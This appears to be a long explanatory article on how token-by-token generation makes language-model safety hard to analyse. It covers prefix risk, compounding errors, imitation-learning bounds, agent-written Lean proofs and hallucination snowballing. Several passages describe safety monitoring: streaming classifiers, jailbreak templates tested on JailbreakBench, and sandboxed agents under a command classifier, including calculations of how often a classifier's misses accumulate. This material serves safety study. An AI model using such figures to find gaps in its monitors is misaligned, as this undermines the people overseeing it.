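# Why token-by-token generation makes language models harder to analyse for safety

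## How a model writes one token at a time, and how that differs from classifying an input

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a question, the network computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A surrounding program picks one piece, adds it to the question and feeds the longer text back in. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. Most deployed commercial models work this way, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The main exceptions are diffusion language models, which start from a corrupted sequence and fill in many positions in parallel. Some of these are now in production too.

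Safety researchers want to know how likely a language model is to write something harmful, and what would make that less likely. Many of the mathematical tools for answering such questions, including proofs that an attacker cannot flip a system's answer, were developed for classifiers, which take one input, such as an email, and return one label, such as "spam". Several of the assumptions behind those tools don't hold for language models because of how these models generate text.

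### The generation loop

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI roughly estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. Developers usually build it by starting from the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols into a new one. Vocabularies have grown over time. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2, 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

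The machine-learning writer Raschka traces a single step using the prompt "Every effort moves you". A tokenizer turns the prompt into a list of token numbers. The network processes the list and returns a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A decoding rule then picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and developers can adjust the draw. A low "temperature" shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a "top k" limit excludes all but the k most likely. If the draw yields a comma, the program appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on the extended text. The loop repeats until the model emits a special end-of-text token, the reply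 reaches a length limit, or the application applies its own stopping rule.

The network always gives the same distribution for the same text. Randomness enters only when the program samples a token from that distribution, so repeated calls with one prompt generally give different replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes generation this way, as a loop that applies a fixed function to the text to get a distribution, samples a token from it and appends that token to the text.

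The loop also has no step for taking a token back. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of left-to-right generation that the model commits to its decisions in sequence and has difficulty revisiting them. A model can write "that was wrong" after a mistake, but the mistake stays in the text it uses to predict everything that follows. The same holds for the internal tokens that reasoning models write before the answer, which users do not see, because the same loop produces them.

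### The probability of a whole reply

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a reply of $T$ tokens. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that the model produces exactly this reply:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken from the model's next-token distribution at that step. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "cannot" 0.5 after "I", and "help" 0.4 after "I cannot". The probability that the reply opens with "I cannot help" is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

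This formula is exact. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it applies to any distribution over sequences, so a flexible enough next-token predictor can represent all of them. A perfectly safe writer could therefore, in principle, work one token at a time. The analysis is hard because the network supplies only the individual factors, while questions about safety concern whole replies.

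We can picture the possible replies to a prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, every node has one branch for each token in the vocabulary, and every path from the root to a leaf is one reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path, and the probability that the model gives a harmful reply is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful ones. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tree as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. This works because each state is the whole prefix, meaning the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

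### What changes from a classifier to a generator

Generating one token is itself a classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. Generating text differs from classifying an input because the model repeats this step, adding each token to the input for the next.

A feed-forward classifier passes its input through the network once and returns one output. An analyst can read the probability that it will label an email as spam directly from that output. A language model returns a sequence of perhaps several hundred sampled tokens, and none of the network's outputs is the probability that the finished sequence will be harmful.

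Nobody can get that number by listing the possible replies either. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, take a vocabulary $V$ of about 50,000 tokens and a reply length $L$ of about 100. The number of possible replies is $|V|^L$, or $50{,}000^{100}$, which has 470 digits. The size of this space also changes what counts as a failure. When a classifier has a handful of labels, almost any change of label matters. Ghitu and Wicker show how text differs, using advice on cleaning a kitchen surface. Changing the first word from "You" to "To" does not affect the advice's safety, but replacing the water in "bleach and water" with ammonia makes it dangerous. An analyst of generated text has to specify which changes matter, across a set of replies too large to write out.

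Errors can also affect later output when a model generates text, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. A spam filter's labels never return to its input, so mislabelling one message does not change how it handles the next. In a language model, as Ghitu and Wicker put it, changing one token intervenes on the distribution of all the tokens after it, so a small error can grow over a long output. An analyst therefore cannot assess token 50 on the assumption that tokens 1 to 49 are as they should be.

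A classifier usually scores a finished object, but users often read a chatbot's reply while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* warns that partial replies may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores the company offers arrive only once the output is complete. Anthropic instead runs classifiers during generation. According to its *Streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the reply ends with "refusal" as the stated reason, but the application may already have received part of the text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes the trade-off. A verdict on the complete reply may come after the user has seen the harmful part, while holding the reply back until the verdict arrives gives up the speed that was the reason for streaming.

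### The risk of a prefix

This matters more because a single token usually isn't harmful or harmless in itself. Lenin and colleagues give the example of the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A reply can also begin with "I can't help with that" and then give the procedure anyway, and Lenin and colleagues label such a reply unsafe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) faced the same mismatch when they trained monitors, because their labels described entire exchanges between a user and a model but the monitor had to make a prediction at every token.

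Researchers differ on whether a reply can recover once it has turned harmful. Nazeri and colleagues stipulate that it cannot. If a prefix is harmful, so is every continuation of it, just as a robot that has hit an obstacle cannot undo the collision. This assumption fits a recipe for a poison, which stays harmful even if a disclaimer follows. It fits less well when a passage repeats a false rumour in order to rebut it, because whether the opening is harmful depends on the rebuttal that follows.

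Either way, an analyst can ask of any unfinished reply how likely it is to end badly. The risk of a prefix, $q_t$, is the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens:

$$q_t = P(\text{finished reply is harmful} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

Before the model has written anything, $q_0$ is the total risk for that prompt. Once the reply is complete, the risk is either 0 or 1. In between, it obeys a simple rule:

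$$q_t = \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)\; q_{t+1}(v)$$

Here $q_{t+1}(v)$ is the risk after the model adds token $v$. The current risk is the average of the possible risks one token later, weighted by the probability of each token. The next token therefore leaves the risk unchanged on average, though any particular token may raise or lower it sharply. Given labels for the finished replies, one could calculate the risk by starting at the leaves of the tree and working back to the root. This is called backward induction.

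The value of $q_t$ depends on who judges the finished replies and on the decoding settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

For any prompt of interest, the tree is far too big to calculate the risk exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, uses sampling to find the token at which an unsafe reply first becomes unsafe. Its method cuts the reply after each token, has several language models continue from the cut, and passes the completed replies to a judge. It flags the token if at least 85% of the continuations are judged unsafe or controversial. This approximates $q_t$, except that other models write the continuations. The report notes that language models may go on to write harmful text even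 after a token that is innocent in itself, so the method adds a second judge that looks only at the text so far. A prefix can carry a high risk while containing nothing harmful yet, so a monitor that reads unfinished text has to distinguish the risk of future harm from harm already present.

### An example with two openings

Suppose a user sends a harmful request, and the model can begin its reply only by complying or refusing. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

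| Opening | Probability of this opening | Risk after this opening | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.00900 |
| Refusing | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00999 |

The total risk $q_0$ is just under 1%. One reply in a hundred opens by complying, and those replies account for about 90% of the harm.

If something raises the probability of the complying opening from 0.01 to 0.10 and leaves everything after the opening unchanged, the total becomes 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0909, about nine times as much. The total rises only because the model takes the complying branch more often, since each branch is as dangerous as before.

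A tester could easily miss either figure. A tester using greedy decoding would always get the refusing branch, and one who sampled 100 replies at the original settings would still have about a 37% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

Kapoor and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real models. They gave four small open models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and none produced a harmful reply under greedy decoding. They then expanded part of the tree and added up the probability of the harmful branches, which came to 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The tree was eight tokens deep, with at most two branches at each step, so the judge was reading short fragments. The figures are therefore closer to the probability of a harmful-looking opening (the 0.01 in the example) than to the risk of a harmful finished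 reply. Kapoor and colleagues also wrapped 30 of the requests in each of 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled 100 replies to every resulting prompt. Prompts with more harmful probability in the tree still tended to yield harmful replies more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set these probabilities in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network to predict the next token across a very large body of web text. In post-training, they train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

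Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both rely on teacher forcing. At each position the network receives the correct earlier text, whatever it would have written there itself, and training raises the probability it assigns to the correct next token. For a correct response $r$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{t} \log P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Training this way is efficient because the whole text exists in advance, so the computer can process many positions together. During generation, the model must produce token 50 before it can produce token 51. But the network is trained only on correct prefixes, and in use it must continue from text it has generated itself. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as a possible source of cascading errors.

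Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that critics of next-token prediction often conflate two failures. In the first, the model has learned to predict accurately from correct text but makes errors when it runs on its own output. A program that checks the output and backtracks might correct those errors. In the second, teacher forcing, which trains the model to predict each token from the correct preceding text, has failed to produce an accurate predictor, so such a program has no accurate predictions to recover.

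In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is not trained by teacher forcing. It writes complete replies itself, and a separate reward model scores them. Supervised safety training still uses teacher forcing, with a refusal as the correct text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) again writes the loss as a sum over tokens, each predicted from the refusal up to that point, and uses this structure to explain why safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. In the example of the two openings, a dataset of plain refusals trains the model to lower the 0.01. It does not directly train the model to change the 0.9, because it contains no replies that start by complying and then stop.

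## How errors add up over a long output

A model that writes a thousand tokens has a thousand chances to go wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years that this dooms language models. On a slide from a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) writes $e$ for the probability that any one token takes the reply outside the set of correct answers. A reply of $T$ tokens is then correct with probability

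$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^T$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token reply is correct about 37% of the time, and a 200-token reply about 13%. LeCun concludes that these models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and that only a major redesign would fix the problem. He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

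The claim about toxicity makes this an argument about safety as well as accuracy. If every token carries a fixed chance of making the reply harmful, a long enough reply is almost certain to become harmful. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of an error-free output halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows an output only ten times as long for the same chance of being error-free.

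Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun also questioned independence, calling it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

### When the error rate varies

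We can drop the constant rate and keep an exact formula. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is an error, given that every token before it was correct. By the chain rule,

$$P(\text{no error in } T \text{ tokens}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-e_t) \approx \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big)$$

where the approximation holds for small error rates. Everything now depends on how fast the sum grows. If $e_t$ never drops below some fixed level, the sum grows in proportion to the length and the chance of a clean output shrinks exponentially. If $e_t$ falls quickly enough for the sum to level off, the chance of a clean output levels off too, however long the text.

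The rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compares two standards. The stricter one accepts only one exact wording, so a single different token makes the whole output wrong. The looser one accepts any output with the same meaning, including synonyms and paraphrases. The error rate is much lower under the looser standard, but Majumdar proves that reliability still falls exponentially if every step carries at least some fixed chance of a serious error and later tokens cannot undo earlier ones.

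Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk. A few "key" tokens settle a fact, a logical step or a change of topic. Grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest. With $k$ key tokens in an output of $T$, their model is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{T-k}$$

In one study, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended meaningfully on distant context. Suppose that 9% of tokens are key and have an error rate of 1%, while the others have a rate of 0.01%. A 1,000-token output then has about a 37% chance of being entirely correct. If every token had the 1% rate, the chance would be 0.004%.

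That is a large improvement, but the decay is still exponential. If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, a 10,000-token output contains 900 of them, and its chance of being correct is only about 0.005%. For reliability to fall more slowly than exponentially, the number of key tokens, $k$, has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three ways this could happen. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of the length, reliability falls as a power of the length. If $k$ grows with the square root, reliability falls faster than that but still more slowly than exponentially. If $k$ stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, reliability stops falling.

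The evidence doesn't yet show which of these is right. Arbuzov and colleagues present slower growth in $k$ as a hypothesis, but they also describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable". A stable share would mean that $k$ grows in proportion to the text, so the chance of an error-free output would again fall exponentially with length. For the hypothesis to help, the error rate on the other tokens must also fall fast enough, since 10,000 tokens at 0.01% each leave only a 37% chance of no error. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

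The idea that risk is concentrated at a few tokens is useful for safety even if the growth of $k$ is uncertain. In the example of the two openings, almost all the risk depended on one choice at the start of the reply.

### When errors depend on each other

Errors in generated text are not independent, because each one becomes part of the input for the next token. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If 1% of all tokens across many 100-token outputs are wrong and the errors are independent, 37% of the outputs have no errors. If the errors cluster so tightly that one output in a hundred is wrong throughout, 99% have none. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this kind of clustering, in which fewer outputs contain errors but those that do are wrong almost throughout. After a wrong key token, the model tends to write text that is consistent with the mistake, so the result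 is fluent but wrong.

An appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how errors might instead build on each other. Each step starts with the same failure rate $\bar{e}$, and earlier failures raise it in proportion to a constant $c$. The failure rate at step $t$ is then roughly

$$\bar{e}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With a starting rate of 0.1% and $c$ at 0.01, the failure rate reaches about 2% by step 300. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit the constants to data. This kind of feedback affects how much goes wrong after the first error, but it cannot change the chance that an output contains no errors, because until the first error there is nothing to feed back.

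Some experiments show reliability falling faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with a single right answer. Accuracy fell sharply, typically at task lengths between 10 and 300, even though the models could attend to 100,000 tokens or more. To explain the drop, the study proposes that errors at different positions reinforce each other, but its equations also let later errors affect earlier ones, which can't happen during token-by-token generation.

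### When the model can recover

Miranda suggests testing the formula against a simple rival that allows recovery, a Markov chain with two states. At each token the output is either good or bad. A good output turns bad with probability $p$, and a bad one turns good again with probability $r$. If $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula with $p$ in place of $e$. If $r$ is above zero, the share of outputs in the good state settles at

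$$\frac{r}{p+r}$$

and stays there however long the text gets.

If $p = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$ (values again invented for illustration), a good output turns bad about once in 1,000 tokens, and a bad stretch lasts 20 tokens on average.

| Length in tokens | In the good state at the end | Never in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.005% |

At 1,000 tokens, about 98% of outputs end in the good state, but only 37% stay in it throughout. The other 61% go bad at some point and recover. Improving recovery by raising $r$ to 0.5 increases the share that end well to 99.8%, but it doesn't change the share that stay good throughout (the right-hand column). To raise that share, a developer has to lower $p$.

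The relevant column depends on how people use the output. Someone who wants the answer to a maths problem can ignore a wrong turn that the model later corrected. But if a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison and then retracts them, the user still has the instructions. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes a customer database doesn't restore it by noticing the mistake. When a later correction can't undo the harm, the exponential formula applies again, as long as $p$ stays constant. Nazeri and colleagues' rule that every continuation of a harmful prefix is harmful amounts to setting $r$ to zero.

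The two ways of counting also give different weight to the timing of an error. If only the end of the output counts, early errors are nearly harmless. In this example, an output that is bad 100 tokens before the end has a 2.5% chance of finishing bad, close to the 2% for any output, while one that is bad five tokens before the end has a 77% chance. If any harm along the way counts, an error at token 10 is as serious as one at token 990.

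LeCun could reply that $e$ never included recoverable mistakes. On the slide, an error is a token that takes the reply outside the set of correct answers, so no later token can bring it back. A mistake that the model later corrects would not count, provided a corrected reply is still correct. This defence keeps the formula but weakens the conclusion, because unrecoverable errors may be far rarer than visible mistakes, and there is no reason to expect their rate to be constant.

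Arbuzov and colleagues say that models routinely correct themselves in the middle of a reply, while *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. Both claims can be true, because the mistaken words stay in the input even when later words overrule them. The real recovery rate probably depends on the kind of mistake, how long the error has continued and whether the model's training included examples of recovery. The two-state chain includes none of these factors. Miranda proposes fitting the chain to real success rates at different lengths but reports no measurements.

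### What imitation learning adds

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars have studied the same problem. The simplest way to teach a program to drive is behaviour cloning, which means recording an expert driver and training the program to predict the expert's action in each situation. A small steering error can take the car somewhere the expert never went. The recordings contain no examples from there, so further errors become more likely and the car drifts off the road. Next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning in which the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. Exposure bias is the same kind of drift in a language model's output.

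Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad the drift can get, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, recount. Suppose the learner can earn one point per step, and that it departs from the expert at a rate $\varepsilon$ in situations the expert would have met. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one departure is at most $\varepsilon T$. A departure can cost everything the learner would have earned in the remaining steps, which is at most $T$ points. The expected loss is therefore at most

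$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the learner can lose up to 1 point out of 100 over 100 steps, but up to 100 points out of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Ross and Bagnell also showed that the loss can grow this fast in a problem with three states.

DAgger, an algorithm Ross and colleagues published in 2011, addresses this drift by changing the training data. The learner chooses the actions, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains on these labels, which include examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

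How much this helps depends on recoverability, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that amount is a small constant $\mu$, the bound on DAgger's loss grows with $\mu T$, in proportion to the length instead of its square. If a single action can cause the maximum possible loss, $\mu$ is as large as $T$ and the bound grows with the square of the length again. In text, a clumsy sentence has a low $\mu$ because a good writer could carry on from it, while revealing someone's password has a high $\mu$ because nothing written afterwards can make it secret again.

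For years the square looked like the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster and colleagues showed that this price depends on how the learner is scored in training. The older analysis counted disagreements step by step. Language models instead maximise a sum of logarithms that equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so training fits them to whole sequences. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, and suppose that this set includes one that matches the expert exactly. With $n$ training sequences, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned model then satisfies

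$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the learner's probability distribution over complete texts is from the expert's.

This bound does not depend on the length $T$. If we score each finished reply as 1 when it is safe and 0 when it is harmful, the learned model's average score falls short of the expert's by at most $D_H$. When the expert always gives the same reply to a prompt, the right-hand side also limits the chance that the learner gets even one token wrong. Under these conditions the total error over a reply is bounded, so the error per token cannot stay fixed at $e$ and has to be smaller when replies are longer.

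The result relies on the network using the same parameters at every position. If the learner had to learn a separate model for each position, a factor of $T$ would return. Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In simplified experiments with text, performance was largely independent of length, although they call these results more nuanced.

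These results don't guarantee that a chatbot is safe. For a network with billions of parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is so large that we can conclude little about any particular model from the bound. The "expert" is whoever wrote the training text, so a perfect imitator of web text would also imitate its harmful parts. The bound also averages over prompts like those in training, while an attacker can choose unusual ones.

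The set of models may also not include a perfect match for the target. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out that a network of limited size may be unable to represent all the text on the internet, and that a small model may be unable to copy a large one. They show that the error can then depend on length again. Suppose the best available model has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the target. Ordinary training on texts of $T$ tokens can settle on a different model, whose squared distance grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2 T$ until it reaches a constant. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, training on 1,000-token texts might produce a model with a squared distance near 0.1.

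A better training method could avoid this in principle, because the data contain enough information to find a model within a constant factor of the best one, but the known method takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every objective that adds up a loss token by token, including those that methods such as DAgger use, has a worst case in which the gap grows at least in proportion to $T$. For one simple family of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

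These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close today's models come to them. But the two papers together show that errors grow with length when the model is an imperfect fit to its target, and that writing one token at a time is not enough on its own to cause this. The growth can be hard to remove by training.

### When the model never learned the right token

Compounding errors arise during inference, when mistakes in the model's own output lead to more mistakes. To show that training by teacher forcing can also fail, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which errors don't build up gradually. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with $d$ paths leading out from a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to a given goal. The task is easy to solve backwards, because only one route leads from the goal to the centre.

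Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles. The models learned to reproduce every training answer, but on new puzzles of the same shape they found the right path only about one time in $d$, no better than guessing. Teacher forcing had given them a shortcut. In training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can predict every node after the first by looking up what the previous node connects to. That leaves it with too little to learn from about how to choose the first node. When the researchers started the models on a random path, the models nearly always followed it to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models that learned to write the path backwards solved the task.

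In LeCun's formula, the error rate on this task is close to $1 - 1/d$ at a single token and close to zero at every other token. The two failures can also combine. *Looking beyond the next token* describes how a model that never learned the difficult token will probably get it wrong and then have to continue from that wrong guess.

A program that checks and backtracks cannot recover a plan that the model never learned, but if it can recognise the goal, it will still find the path by searching, after about $d$ attempts. How long the search takes depends heavily on how often the program can check. Suppose a task has ten choices in a row, each with five options, and the model guesses every time. The program needs about ten million full answers on average if it can check only the finished answer, but about 50 single guesses if it can check each choice before moving on.

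### What very long proofs show

In the second half of 2026, teams of AI agents produced correct work far longer than LeCun's argument seems to allow. They wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running the company's Claude model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof took 11 days to write and is 13 million lines long. Without corrections, the agents would have needed an error rate below about one in 19 million lines to have an even chance of writing that much without a mistake.

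A longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, followed in October. The theorem's original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines. The human record contained errors too, including 34 noteworthy departures that the team had to resolve. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verified every logical step.

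In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described 1,000 agents reproducing the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours. They had a head start of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. This time no researcher steered them. Their proof was a seventh as long as the original and took a third as many output tokens.

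The agents made mistakes. Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and they succeeded only after moving to a platform with a shared map of the theorems and how they depended on each other. Many agents wrote the roughly six billion tokens over many attempts, rather than as one continuous text. The proofs therefore refute the conclusion that long, correct outputs are out of reach without a major redesign, though the formula could still hold for a model that writes a long text in one go with nobody checking. Miranda had argued a few months earlier that researchers should compare autoregressive models with and without a checker.

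In Majumdar's analysis, a checker that replaces a faulty prefix with a correct one stops errors from compounding, because the old error no longer raises the chance of new ones. Checking each part of an output separately can also reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof has 60 parts and the agents have a 50% chance of getting each part right. If they could check only the whole proof, they would need about $10^{18}$ attempts on average. If they could check each part separately, they would need about 120.

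Checkers like this are rarely available for safety. Lean can determine whether each step of a proof is valid, and valid steps always add up to a valid proof. But no program can settle whether a sentence is harmful, and harmless sentences can add up to a harmful reply. Majumdar notes that checks on unfinished text also can't assess qualities that depend on words the model has not yet written. Code suits this kind of checking because many of its rules are local, such as the rule that brackets must match. Whether a statement is harmful often depends on wider context, as when a passage repeats a rumour in order to rebut it.

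Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics. When Lean rejects a proof, the agents lose some computing time and try again, and nobody has relied on the faulty version. The bad stretches in the two-state chain happen before anyone sees the output. But a chatbot that streams its reply shows users the text as it is generated, and an agent's command can take effect as soon as it runs.

Even Lean cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the example of "every prime above 2 is odd", which a careless translation might apply only to primes equal to 4. Lean would accept the proof because no such primes exist, but the theorem would be worthless. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that its version of Fermat's theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard community library. In *Formalizing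 Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that acceptance by Lean is not a sufficient measure of quality, and propose a wider audit. Fermat's theorem has an agreed statement to compare against, but developers have to write their own definition of "harmful".

The November experiment used both kinds of checking. Lean checked the proofs. To keep the agents safe, Martin and colleagues ran them in sandboxes without internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and had a monitor review the agents' actions afterwards. Checking a command before it runs lowers $p$, the rate at which harm occurs, so it helps with harms that recovery cannot undo. But suppose that one command in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier blocks 95% of those. The chance that no harmful command gets through is then 95% over 1,000 commands, but less than 1% over 100,000.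 This assumes that the misses are independent, but an agent that happens on a kind of harmful command the classifier doesn't recognise could keep using it.

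## How a model's own mistakes change what it writes next

When a model continues its own text, that text includes any mistakes it has already made. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before explaining. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered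 no. When checked this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false explanations and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

Testing whether a large number is prime takes a chain of calculations that the network can't complete in the single pass that produces one token, yet the models committed to an answer in their first token. 9677 is prime, so once a model had said it wasn't, any factors it then gave had to be false. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers still contained a false claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately.

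Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these false claims. But the experiment doesn't show how much the first mistake raised the chance of another, because it didn't compare what models wrote after a right and a wrong opening to the same question. A model inclined to say "no" would also have scored well on the follow-up questions without knowing the answers, because the claims were all false and "no" was nearly always correct.

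### Three explanations for a run of errors

A model might make several errors in a row because the topic is hard, in which case it would have made the later ones anyway. It might also make them because models tend to become less accurate as their input grows, even when everything in it is correct. Or the earlier mistakes might themselves make further mistakes more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. To isolate self-conditioning, an experimenter has to vary the errors in the earlier text while keeping its topic and length the same.

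*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which models kept a running total. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the total and reply with the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

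Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model had properly updated its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the constant error rate that LeCun's formula assumes.

To find out why accuracy drops over a long conversation, researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong. They kept the format the same and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier total was correct, any drop since the first turn had to come from the longer context. Larger models lost less accuracy in this case, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But as the share of planted errors rose, accuracy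 at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. The task and the length of the conversation had not changed, so the errors must have caused this further drop.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of a useful ability. Models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt because they have learned to continue patterns, so a record full of wrong totals makes another wrong total likely.

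### Carrying an error forward and making a new one

A wrong number can spread through a text without the model making any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) used a 400-step bookkeeping task to separate carried-over errors from new ones in Qwen3-8B. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the record if its code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

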